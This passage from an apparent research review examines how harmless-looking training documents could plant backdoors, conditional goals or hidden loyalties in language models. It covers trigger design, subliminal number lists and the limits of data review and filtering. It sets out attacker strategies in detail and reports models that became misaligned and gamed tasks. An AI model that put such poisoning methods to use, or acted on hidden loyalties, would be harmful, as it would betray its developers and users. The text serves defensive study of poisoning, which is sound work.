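An example with two situations shows why this matters for training documents. On an ordinary day or at the end of the month, the assistant can suggest either a rich dish or a cheap one. Two possible goals reward these choices as follows:

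| Goal | Ordinary day, rich | Ordinary day, cheap | End of month, rich | End of month, cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Please the user's palate | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Please the palate, but save money at the end of the month | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If every training document shows the assistant suggesting a rich dish on an ordinary day, the documents fit both goals equally well, and even ten thousand of them don't change the odds between the two. A few documents showing the assistant suggesting a cheap dish at the end of the month would favour the second goal, and a reviewer would approve those too.

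If a reviewer would reject the conditional aim on sight, the two goals lead to the same behavior in every harmless situation. By the rival condition, harmless documents then can't provide evidence for one goal over the other, so which one the learner adopts depends only on its prior.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved a general version. If a learner sees only the situations that an optimal agent visits, the rewards in all other situations are almost unconstrained. The main limit is that they can't be so high that the agent would have gone there. If the learner then applies what it has inferred to very different situations, the result depends mostly on its inductive bias, its built-in preference for some explanations over others. For a broad class of methods, even changing the consequences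 of the same actions can remove every guarantee.

Skalse and colleagues also point out that ambiguity doesn't matter when all the remaining explanations lead to the same result. An attacker who wants the model to suggest cheap recipes at the end of the month needn't care whether it has learned to save money or to serve lentils while lentils are cheap. Observing an agent in several environments can reduce the ambiguity, so the attacker could add other harmless documents in which lentils are expensive and the assistant suggests cabbage.

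*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that the problem is worse when the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is. The paper separates an agent's reward function from its planner, the procedure that turns rewards into actions. Any reward function then fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. For example, an assistant that wants to save users money and always chooses the best way to do it would suggest the same recipes in every situation as one that wants to waste their money but always chooses the worst way to do that.

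A preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the second assistant, because reversing both the aim and the planner adds very little complexity. A planner that ignores rewards and reproduces the observed behaviour is among the simplest explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about which aims and planners are reasonable, and that no observation can supply them. People seem to share such assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. A model trained on human writing has probably learned many of them, so it would favour the thrifty assistant over the incompetent spendthrift.

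The difference between these two assistants doesn't matter to an attacker, because they behave identically. Whether the model learns an aim or only a habit matters more, because the two extend differently to situations the documents don't cover. At the end of the month, a model with the habit suggests lentils, while a model with the aim may also ask what is left in the fridge. Gemma, which chose correctly when its trigger appeared but could not report having a backdoor, seems to have learned something closer to a habit.

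### Why training tends to drop the condition

When the documents fit several explanations, what the model learns depends on which one training favours. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, or to behave badly in general. Both fit the training examples, but models usually learn the general behaviour, which is called emergent misalignment. In the team's early results, a model trained on 6,000 such examples gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. Surveyed experts had failed to predict such a broad effect, which suggests that reviewers' intuitions about what a model will infer are unreliable.

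The model can learn the narrow version. When the researchers added a penalty for changing its answers outside medicine, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. They then compared the narrow and general solutions in three ways.

They measured efficiency by scaling each trained change to the model up or down and recording the loss, which is the model's prediction error on the training examples. When each change was scaled to the size that minimized its loss, the general solution had a lower loss than the narrow one and was usually a smaller change to the model.

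To measure stability, they replaced the trained change x with

√(1 − ε²)·x + ε·y,

where y is random noise at right angles to x and ε sets how much of it to mix in. At every noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow solution. It was also unstable in a more practical sense, because it turned back into the general one when the researchers removed the penalty and continued training.

The general solution had more influence on the model's predictions for text similar to its pretraining data, which suggests that this solution draws on a distinction the model already uses widely.

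The general solution fits the medical examples better, even though both solutions call for bad advice there, possibly because a conditional model sometimes fails to detect its condition. Suppose all the training examples show cheap recipes at the end of the month. A model that always favours cheap recipes might give the right answer a probability of 90%, for an average loss of −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11. A conditional model might give it 95% when it detects the end of the month but only 1% when it doesn't. If it misses the condition in one example out of twenty, its average loss is higher, at 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 4.6 ≈ 0.28, because the large loss on that example outweighs the slightly lower loss on the other nineteen.

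These results count against finely conditioned targets, because someone who supplies only examples of the behaviour under the condition will probably teach the model to behave that way unconditionally, and the developer's ordinary tests will then reveal it. A supplier of documents also cannot add a penalty to the training objective. Mixing in good advice on other topics was a poor substitute in the team's early experiments. When bad medical advice made up a sixth of the data, the model still became generally misaligned. At a dilution of 1 to 12, the model was no longer generally misaligned, but it also gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

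Other researchers doubt that the general solution is as general as this suggests. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far each test prompt was from the average training prompt in the untrained model's activations. The further a prompt was, the less misaligned the trained model's answers were. The rank correlation averaged −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and training data, compared with about −0.07 for the untrained models. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, cut misalignment by an average of 52.5%.

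Soligo and colleagues had also found that models trained on different harmful data converge on the same internal direction for misalignment. Li and colleagues confirmed this for similar kinds of data, but not across formats. In one model, the cosine similarity was 0.77 between the directions for medical and financial advice (1 would mean identical), but −0.04 between those for medical advice and insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found the effect brittle. A few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost immediately, but this was largely because the good answers differed in length from the bad ones.

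A learned disposition can therefore depend on how closely the input resembles the training examples, even if nobody specified that condition. This helps an attacker only a little, because the behaviour fades gradually as inputs become less similar to those examples, and where it stops depends on details such as format.

### Clean examples that create a backdoor

Examples of normal behaviour in similar situations can make the condition more precise. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes that were unsafe only when the dish contained fish. With a fifth of the recipes unsafe, the model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but when three of these questions had a maritime theme, it gave misaligned answers 1.4%, 4.3% and 8.7% of the time. A reviewer would reject the unsafe recipes but not the safe ones, which confined the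 misalignment to maritime contexts.

In that experiment, the harmful examples taught a disposition and the harmless ones restricted it. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that harmless examples can also make a model learn a disposition it otherwise wouldn't. They named the effect after homeopathy, a pseudoscience whose followers believe that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

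Each of their main experiments combined two kinds of example. The triggered examples contained a trigger and came from a source chosen to pass on some trait. The clean examples were of the same kind but had neither the trigger nor the trait. The researchers then measured how often the trait appeared when the trigger was present:

| Experiment | Trait | Triggered examples, no clean ones | With clean examples |
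|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists | Answering in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Bird names | A 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Gamed tasks | Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Images of digits | Reading other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The first experiment used subliminal learning. A teacher model instructed to answer in German continued lists of numbers for a user called Michael, and the same model without that instruction continued lists for other users. No training example contained any German. A student trained on 5,000 of Michael's lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 of the other users' lists, the student answered in German in 72% of conversations that mentioned Michael and in none of the others. In a second model, Gemma 3 4B, the rate rose from 0% to 98.7%.

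In the bird experiment, the assistant used outdated bird names when answering Michael and current ones when answering other users. After training on 600 examples with Michael and 20,000 with other users, the student adopted a 19th-century manner in most of its answers to Michael, even on subjects such as energy and immigration. The rates are probably too high, because the model that judged the answers was lenient. A person checked 220 of Gemma's answers that the judge had accepted and found a coherent persona in only 55.5% of them, and a stricter second rater accepted even fewer.

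The result for misalignment is smaller. The triggered examples showed an assistant gaming the stated criterion of a task, under a system prompt that told it to care only about passing. Under that prompt, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 6.7% to 15.7%, which is a clear but modest increase because the untrained model already gave such answers 4.3% of the time. The two training sets were the same size, but the one that produced the higher rate had only a fifth as many triggered examples. Under a normal prompt, the rate stayed at about 4.5%.

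The image experiment suggests that the effect is not limited to language models. The researchers trained a small network on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and mislabelled as 7. The network seldom classified other digits with the patch as 7. After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, it did so 60.5% of the time.

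The patch had a different effect on the digits 0 to 4 themselves. Without clean images, the network read nearly all of them as 7 when they had the patch and 83.5% when they didn't. Adding clean images stopped it from misreading the unpatched digits, but it still read the patched ones as 7. The clean images therefore confined the behaviour to patched images for familiar digits, as the safe recipes had done, but also spread it to new digits.

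### Two explanations for the same examples

Clarke and colleagues explain these results with a regression model, which divides the credit for an outcome among its possible causes. Each of Michael's lists offers two possible causes for the teacher's trait: the task of continuing a list and the name Michael. If the student attributes the trait to the task, it won't answer in German in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks it to continue a list.

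Training also tends to keep the student close to the original model. In the regression, this has the same effect as adding imaginary examples without the trait, of which a contain only the task and c contain only the name. The task is a much more prominent feature than a name, so a smaller change to the model is enough to attach the trait to it. This makes a much smaller than c. With n_p triggered and n_c clean examples, the student attributes to the name a fraction

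L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

of the trait. Here q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the triggered ones, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for the same task.

The paper's illustration uses a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 triggered examples and no clean ones, 50 imaginary examples count against the task and 1,500 against the name. The task therefore gets 30 times as much credit as the name, and L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30) ≈ 0.03. Raising the number of triggered examples to 100,000 barely changes L, because each example contains both possible causes.

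Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task brings the number of examples against the task to 100,050. The number against the name is still 1,500, so L rises to 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015) ≈ 0.76. If the added examples are unrelated to the task, q is 0 and L stays at 0.03.

Both "German for Michael" and "German in number tasks" fit all of Michael's lists, but Alice's lists rule out the second. Alice's lists are also completely harmless, and a developer might well have collected them for some other purpose, so an attacker might need to supply only the triggered examples.

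The students' activations support this account. An instruction to answer in German moves the original model's activations in a particular direction, and the researchers measured how far training had moved each student's activations in that direction. In the student trained only on Michael's lists, the shift was about 14% as large as the instruction's when a prompt mentioned Michael and about 7% when it mentioned someone else. In the student trained on the mixture, it was about 82% for Michael, while for other names the activations changed in a direction nearly at right angles to the instruction's.

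### Controls and limits

The longer training that comes with adding clean examples does not explain the result. A student trained on the 5,000 triggered lists alone, for as long as the largest mixture took, still never answered in German. A student with 100,000 triggered lists and no clean ones answered in German at most 4% of the time. When the researchers removed the names from all examples, the rate fell to 0% in all nine settings, so the student needed a feature that distinguished the triggered examples from the clean ones.

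The clean examples also had to resemble the triggered ones. When general instructions and answers replaced the clean number lists, the rate stayed at 0%. In the bird experiment, the most effective clean examples gave the modern names of the same birds whose old names Michael received. The requirement was looser for misalignment, where general instruction data still raised the rate to 9.7%, compared with 15.7% for closely matching tasks.

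The student also needed a minimum number of triggered examples. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B learned nothing from 400 triggered lists, but with 500 it answered Michael in German 18% of the time by the end of training. Gemma needed a few thousand. The regression predicts a ceiling of this kind, since in the illustration above 500 triggered examples can never bring L above 0.25, however many clean ones there are. But the minimum also shifted with the training settings, so a developer can't treat 400 as a safe number.

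The regression also wrongly implies that triggered examples alone are never enough. Gemma learned to answer Michael in German from about 50,000 of them, without any clean data. The language-model experiments used only two small models and covered fine-tuning but not pretraining. When the researchers trained all of Gemma's parameters, all nine runs learned the backdoor, but six later lost it.

These findings weaken the argument that training drops conditions. A model learns the general solution when every example comes from within the condition. Clean examples contradict that solution, so it no longer fits the data best. This does not explain why good advice on other topics did so little to produce a model that gave bad advice only about medicine. The good advice may not have been similar enough to the medical advice, or misalignment may be harder to confine to a topic than to a name.

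Clarke and colleagues also give much better evidence about conditions and links than about goals. Answering in German is a habit, and a 19th-century persona is broader but still not a goal. None of the experiments tested whether the model would find new ways to achieve a goal whenever Michael appeared.

The number lists are a serious problem for review, however. A list of integers for a user called Michael is harmless, looks ordinary and contains no sign of German. A cautious developer might also train a small model on all 5,000 suspect lists as a test. That model would show the backdoor 0% of the time, but the same lists could still create one when included in the full training set.

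### Natural conditions and arbitrary ones

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes triggers made of particular rare tokens from triggers based on meaning. A serial number, being an arbitrary string, is an example of the first kind, and the topic of the sea is an example of the second.

A model can recognise a natural condition in wordings that no document contains. After training on fish recipes, GPT-4o misbehaved when a prompt mentioned someone bored on a fishing trip. The attacker has less control over when the model misbehaves, because the documents don't specify exactly which prompts meet the condition. Unlike a random string, which nobody is likely to guess, a natural condition will also come up by chance in ordinary use, and an auditor can think of testing for it.

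The model cannot infer an arbitrary link from general knowledge, so the documents have to supply it. If the trigger is a serial number picked at random from a million, the documents must carry about 20 bits of information to identify it, as many as it took to identify one composer among a million people.

The attacker can convey those bits in more than one way. *Winter Soldier* taught a secret prompt using texts that never contained it, but the texts were incoherent. Splitting the link across two documents would probably fail for the same reason that models could not connect Russ with Showing. The practical option is a document that contains both the trigger and some trace of the behaviour.

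Such a document doesn't have to look harmful, and it may not even reveal the rule. A document that switched from English to French whenever the same odd Latin phrase appeared would be harmless, but a reviewer could work out the rule if the phrase stood out. With Michael's lists, the reviewer can see the trigger but not the behaviour, because the trace of the behaviour is in the choice of numbers.

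During pretraining, the developers of Gaperon-8B, an openly available model, planted a nine-token Latin trigger that makes it switch from English to French. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that triggers of this kind work partly through the same attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that the model uses for the language in normal text. The model could already write French, so the planted documents had to teach it little more than the link between the trigger and French.

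Such a link can still be hard to find in the finished model. According to *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), the trigger's signal passes through the middle layers separately from the model's usual representation of French. Language probes still classify the text as English in those layers, so an auditor looking there for signs of French would miss the backdoor.

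A link is easier to teach when it agrees with what the model already knows. Clarke and colleagues tried to teach one student to link five languages to five names at once. When the names were Wilhelm for German, Pierre for French, Carlos for Spanish, Dmitri for Russian and Juma for Swahili, the student learned all five links, although its Swahili was repetitive. With five common American names, it learned only the links for German and French. Arbitrary links are possible, as the link between Michael and German shows, but they seem to compete with one another more.

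The same paper shows that a meaningless trigger can work well when the behaviour is easy to learn. A separate experiment used risky financial advice, which a reviewer could recognise as harmful. Students with an invented tag as their trigger gave misaligned answers about 39–44% of the time when the tag was present and at most 3.6% when it was absent. For a trigger that openly asked for bad behaviour, the rate was 49–54%. The two groups trained on different numbers of examples, so the gap between them is weak evidence of how much the trigger's meaning helped.

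Arbitrary triggers are easier to find and remove than natural ones, because a name or tag that always accompanies one source of data is easy to count and delete. Clarke and colleagues suggest that developers remove or standardise such features before mixing data from different sources, though nobody has yet tested this as a defence. A developer loses almost nothing by stripping out user names. Removing a natural trigger, such as every mention of the sea or of the days before payday, would damage the data, and a model would probably still detect the condition from what remained.

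## Which targets need a revealing document

There are four arguments that a target needs a revealing document. Each is partly right, but none shows that every target needs one. The first is that an attacker who wants an arbitrary trigger has to put the link between trigger and behaviour in the training data, which seems to guarantee the reviewer at least one chance to see it. A target might also need a revealing document because it takes too long to describe, because a harmless disposition fits the same documents, or because the model lacks an ability the target requires.

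### Quantity: a target the learner cannot guess

Suppose the target is an assistant with forty tastes that nobody could predict from one another, such as preferring oatcakes to crumpets and rivers to lakes. The learner can't guess them, so the documents have to convey them. According to the quantity argument, some document must therefore describe the target.

The documents must convey the target's description length, which is the number of bits in the shortest message from which the learner could work out the target, given what it has already learned. If the learner's prior probability for the target is P(T), the description length is about −log₂ P(T). Specifying forty tastes, each equally likely to go either way, takes 40 bits. Picking out Erik Satie among a million people takes only about 20, even though everything known about him would fill several books, because the model was already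 trained on those books.

Taşkesen (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Understanding*, supports the premise that the documents must supply these bits. In Taşkesen's model, a teacher sends signals to a learner that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. On average, each signal reduces the learner's uncertainty by exactly the information it carries about the target. If the learner starts with H bits of uncertainty and has identified the target after n signals, then on average

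I₁ + I₂ + … + Iₙ = H,

where each I is the information that a signal adds to the earlier ones.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the equation fixes only the sum. At least one document must carry H/n bits or more, but with 40 bits and 5,000 documents that is only 0.008 bits. Even if each taste has its own document, a reviewer who reads the one about oatcakes still can't tell which of 2³⁹ possible assistants, or about 550 billion, is the target. A long description requires more documents, which gives a reviewer who keeps totals more to count, but it doesn't have to make any single document revealing.

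Documents can also convey a target without describing it. Taşkesen notes that a signal can carry information about the target while being about something else, as the number lists from a cat-loving teacher did. Theorists of teaching try to exclude some of these exchanges. *Preference-based Teaching* (2017) discusses "coding tricks", in which the learner merely decodes the examples. It rules them out by requiring a learner that has settled on a concept to keep it after seeing more examples consistent with that concept. An attacker doesn't have to follow that rule, but does need a code that the model already has. The starting parameters that a student shares with its teacher seem to provide one.

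### Separation: a rival that fits everything

The separation argument assumes that some harmless rival starts out at least as probable as the target, and that every document the reviewer passes is at least as probable under that rival as under the target. If both premises are true, only a document the reviewer would stop could make the target more probable than the rival. The argument adds prior odds to the rival condition, and it is valid for a learner that follows Bayes' rule.

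*MAP- and MLE-Based Teaching* (2023) studies learners that choose the single most probable explanation. Such a learner can't learn a concept that is never the unique best explanation of any observations the teacher may use. What can be taught can also depend on how the observations are assumed to have been drawn. In one of the paper's small examples, no sequence of two observations teaches a certain concept under one assumption, but a pair of observations teaches it under another.

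The best objection is that priors shift with the rest of the training data. Suppose a model may favour one of twenty cafés or none, and nineteen harmless documents have shown it indifferent to every café except the Marigold. If the learner began 99% sure that assistants have no favourite café, and split the other 1% equally among the twenty, it still favours "none" over the Marigold by 1,980 to 1. But suppose the training data also includes many stories about household assistants in other towns, each with a favourite café. If these stories make the learner 99% sure that an assistant does have a favourite, then after the same nineteen documents it favours the Marigold over "none" by about 5 to 1. None of the stories mentions the Marigold, and a reviewer has no reason to reject any of them.

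A defender of the argument can reply that the stories are documents too, and that they are more probable if assistants have favourites, so the second premise was false. This reply keeps the argument valid but makes the second premise much harder to check, because it now covers every document in the corpus, including those the developer collected for other purposes. In Homeopathic Learning, for example, harmless lists for other users made the model reply to Michael in German.

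A reviewer also cannot look up the learner's prior. Some teaching theory avoids this difficulty by assuming a uniform prior. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (2013) shows that the teaching dimension corresponds to a Bayesian learner that initially treats all hypotheses as equally likely. Real models favour some hypotheses over others, as when GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul instead of Ankara. Developers can use this to their advantage, since further training on ordinary helpfulness should strengthen the model's prior for helpfulness relative to any hidden aim.

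### Linking: a connection nobody could infer

A model can infer that people save money at the end of the month, but it has no prior information connecting Michael with German. The linking argument assumes that the documents must supply such a connection, that a single document must mention both of the things being connected, and that a reviewer who sees both will notice the connection.

The first assumption is close to true by definition. The two-hop results give some support to the second, but it doesn't always hold, since the texts in *Winter Soldier* linked a prompt to a response without containing either.

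The third assumption is the weakest, because a document can contain a link without revealing it, as Michael's number lists do. Even a readable link can be hard to pick out. Suppose a user's message has 50 noticeable features, one of which is a lighthouse, and the assistant's reply has 30, one of which is lentil soup. The document then contains 1,500 possible links, and nothing distinguishes the attacker's link from the rest. If each of the other links has a one-in-ten chance of recurring in any other document from the same attacker, comparing four of the documents leaves about 1.5 false links on average, and comparing six leaves 0.015. A reviewer who knew which documents to compare could therefore find the link quickly, but could not find it by judging each document alone. The argument does work when the link is conspicuous, as in the backdoor documents of Souly and colleagues.

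### Skill: an ability the model lacks

An assistant that hasn't learned Welsh can't recommend the Marigold in Welsh. If a target needs an ability the model lacks, the training data must include material that teaches it. The skill argument depends on the reviewer stopping that material.

Taşkesen formalizes this argument. In Taşkesen's model, each concept has prerequisites, and a learner who lacks them gets no information from a lesson, however often the teacher repeats or rephrases it. The chance of success is zero when there are too few lessons to cover the prerequisites and one when there are enough. This all-or-nothing rule is an assumption, and neural networks often learn things partially.

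Models can also learn abilities from documents ostensibly about something else. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* gives the example of GPT-2, which learned some basic French from English documents that occasionally quoted a French sentence. A reviewer who rejected every French document would still have approved these English ones.

The other weak point is the assumption that a reviewer will stop the material. Nobody would reject a Welsh textbook, and developers deliberately teach most of the abilities that a loyalty or a plan requires, such as working out what someone wants, keeping a confidence and carrying out a long task. The argument therefore applies only to abilities that the developer is trying to keep out. Even then, the material may be objectionable without revealing what somebody wants the model to do with the ability.

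### Does removed knowledge come back?

Filtering out the obvious teaching material would achieve little if a model could recover the ability from the documents that remained. *Position* (2026), which warns that censors could use the tools of AI alignment, assumes instead that a model can't produce information that was missing from pretraining unless someone supplies it later.

In the best-known test, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025, *Deep Ignorance*) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to dangerous biology. Their strongest filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed 8.42% of the main pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in a shorter final stage. They tested the models on harmless questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

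| Test | No filter | Strongest filter | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 42.97% | 35.37% | 25% |
| Each answer scored separately | 36.34% | 24.44% | 25% |
| General knowledge and reasoning (average) | 56.05% | 55.53% | – |

The filtered model did no better than guessing when it couldn't compare the answers with one another, so there was no measurable return of the filtered knowledge. But on multiple choice, it kept about 58% of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Test-taking tricks may explain some of this. On the original version of the benchmark, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, but subtler clues may remain. The filtered model may also have used general biology to rule out wrong options, which would count as a partial return of the knowledge. The two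 scores aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly undid a safeguard added to another model after pretraining. The filtered models also resisted prolonged fine-tuning on the kind of text the filter removed. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) challenged that last result in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. When they rescaled the same models' parameters in a way that left their answers unchanged, much of the filtered model's advantage disappeared. This casts doubt on how hard the knowledge is to restore, but not on the filtered models' lower scores before any attempt to restore it.

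In other experiments, some removed material did return. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, trained billion-parameter models on Wikipedia with and without particular articles. They looked at facts that apparently appeared in only one article. Without that article, the model lost many of these facts but still rated others as more probable than plausible wrong answers. They suggest that it inferred these from shared knowledge or a closely related article. Some were probably correct by chance, since the researchers sorted the facts by whether the model got them right. Still, if even a few were real inferences, the assumption in *Position* is too strong.

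Skills that share a basis with permitted material return more readily. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text, then measured how well the models predicted the effects of mutations. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins (95% interval 13–60%) and 99% as much on other proteins. The filtered models had apparently learned something about viruses from non-viral proteins.

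Up to a few billion parameters, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models has widened with size, even though larger models might be expected to infer more from what remains. Maiwald and colleagues found this for proteins, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found it for medicine. In the medical experiment, a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained after document filtering predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing power. After token filtering, it did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth. The difference suggests that much of the medical ability left after document filtering came from medical words inside documents that had passed the filter.

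Evidence from a model in wide use is less encouraging for filtering. OpenAI reduced the biology data used to train its open model gpt-oss, but *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) found that its performance on biology was "not off trend" compared with the company's o4-mini, whose data had not been reduced in the same way. The missing knowledge may have been recoverable from the remaining data, or the filter may have left too much in. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers often don't report how much data they filtered, which makes such results hard to compare. It also treats as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from benign data that passes a filter.

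A model that lacks an ability because the relevant text was filtered out of its training data may still be close to acquiring it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) repeatedly pushed a model away from medical text during pretraining. To match an unfiltered model's performance on such text, that model then needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical fine-tuning as a model whose training data had only been filtered.

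These results have two limits as evidence about hidden dispositions. Nobody had arranged the remaining documents to teach what the filter removed, whereas an attacker would choose them for that purpose. The experiments also removed knowledge or skills rather than dispositions. O'Brien and colleagues point out that filtering toxic text hasn't reliably produced models that resist toxic behaviour, and they suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies. A disposition is a tendency, so the success of *Deep Ignorance* is evidence about the abilities a target needs, but only weak evidence about the disposition itself.

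### Four questions to ask of any target

The arguments and their objections lead to four questions:

1. How many bits does the learner still need, and over how many documents can the attacker spread them?
2. Does a rival that is at least as probable fit every document that the reviewer would pass?
3. Does the target include an arbitrary link, and would a document containing both ends reveal it?
4. Does the target need an ability that the model lacks and that the reviewer can keep out?

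The table applies them to general classes of target. "Shown" means that researchers have taught a model a target of this class through documents that don't reveal it. "Argued" means that the reasoning supports one answer but no one has tested it directly, and "unknown" means that the reasoning doesn't clearly support either answer.

| Target | Description needed | Main rival | Arbitrary link | Missing ability | Can harmless documents teach it? |
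|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous persona | Short | The persona in some settings only | No | No | Yes (shown) |
| Past outlook | Short | A modern author imitating the period | No | No | Yes (shown) |
| Bare trait | Very short | A habit limited to one topic | No | No | Yes (shown) |
| Liking for a known entity | Short | No preference | Yes | No | Yes (shown for simple likings) |
| Loyalty to a known principal | Short | Helpfulness or mild favouritism | Yes | Perhaps | Unknown |
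| Loyalty to an unknown principal | Longer | Helpfulness or mild favouritism | Yes | Perhaps | Probably not (argued) |
| Goal with a natural condition | Short | A habit, or the same aim at all times | In part | No | Probably, if each action looks harmless (argued) |
| Goal with an arbitrary condition | Longer | A habit with the same trigger | Yes | No | Unknown (shown for habits) |
| Long-range plan | Often long | Several unconnected habits | Depends on the plan | In weaker models | Probably not in weaker models (argued), otherwise unknown |

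The entries for loyalty depend on which alternative explanation the attacker has to rule out. When two museums suit the user equally well, a merely helpful assistant would name the Louvre half the time, so each answer that names it gives one bit of evidence against mere helpfulness, and twenty such answers overcome odds of a million to one. But an assistant that favours the Louvre only in ties would give the same answers as a loyal one. Mild favouritism is also the simpler explanation, and only answers that leave the user worse off would distinguish it from loyalty.

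### What review can guarantee for each class

A reviewer can make sure that no document tells the assistant to be a particular famous character. The model may still adopt the character, since sets of harmless facts have already had that effect, and it may pick up traits that none of the documents mentions. Review is even less effective at keeping a model from learning the outlook of a past era. A reviewer can reject a page that tells an assistant to talk like a Victorian, but has no reason to reject documents that give old names for birds, even though these can teach the same outlook.

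When the target is a bare trait, such as the dislike of spreadsheets, the reviewer can limit how strongly each document shows the trait but not how strongly the documents show it together.

If the target is a liking for a known entity, the reviewer can reject every text that mentions the entity, but the number lists show that this is not enough. A text's origin can matter more than its content here, so it helps to know whether it was written by a model with the same starting parameters as the model being trained.

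Review can offer a conditional guarantee against loyalty to a known principal. If the learner initially assigns favouritism at least as much probability as loyalty, and the reviewer rejects every document that is more probable under loyalty than under favouritism, the remaining documents can't make loyalty the more probable of the two. The reviewer can partly meet the second condition by rejecting answers that sacrifice the user's interests. But nobody can yet confirm what probabilities the learner assigns, or that no other document in the corpus makes loyalty more probable than favouritism.

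A developer can use a stronger safeguard against loyalty to an unknown principal, but only if somebody already suspects that principal. The developer can reject every document that mentions the Marigold and lose very little, and a model that has never read about the café can hardly be loyal to it by name, though it could still be loyal to a role the café happens to fill. If nobody suspects the café, a reviewer would approve its entry in a restaurant guide. The argument that teaching this loyalty requires a revealing document then depends on the model needing much more than an introduction to the café.

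Whether review can keep a model from learning a goal with a natural condition depends on what the model does when the condition holds. If that behaviour is objectionable, the reviewer can reject the documents that show it, and the remaining documents may not distinguish the goal from its harmless alternative. If the behaviour is harmless each time, as with cheap recipes at the end of the month, review can't guarantee that the model won't learn the goal.

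If a disposition depends on an arbitrary condition, such as the user's name, a reviewer can remove that feature from the documents. But the reviewer has to think of the right feature, and can't rule out a link between a feature they can read and something they can't.

A reviewer can withhold specialised knowledge that a long-range plan requires, and the filtering experiments suggest that this makes a real difference. The reviewer can't withhold planning skill, because developers want their models to plan well.
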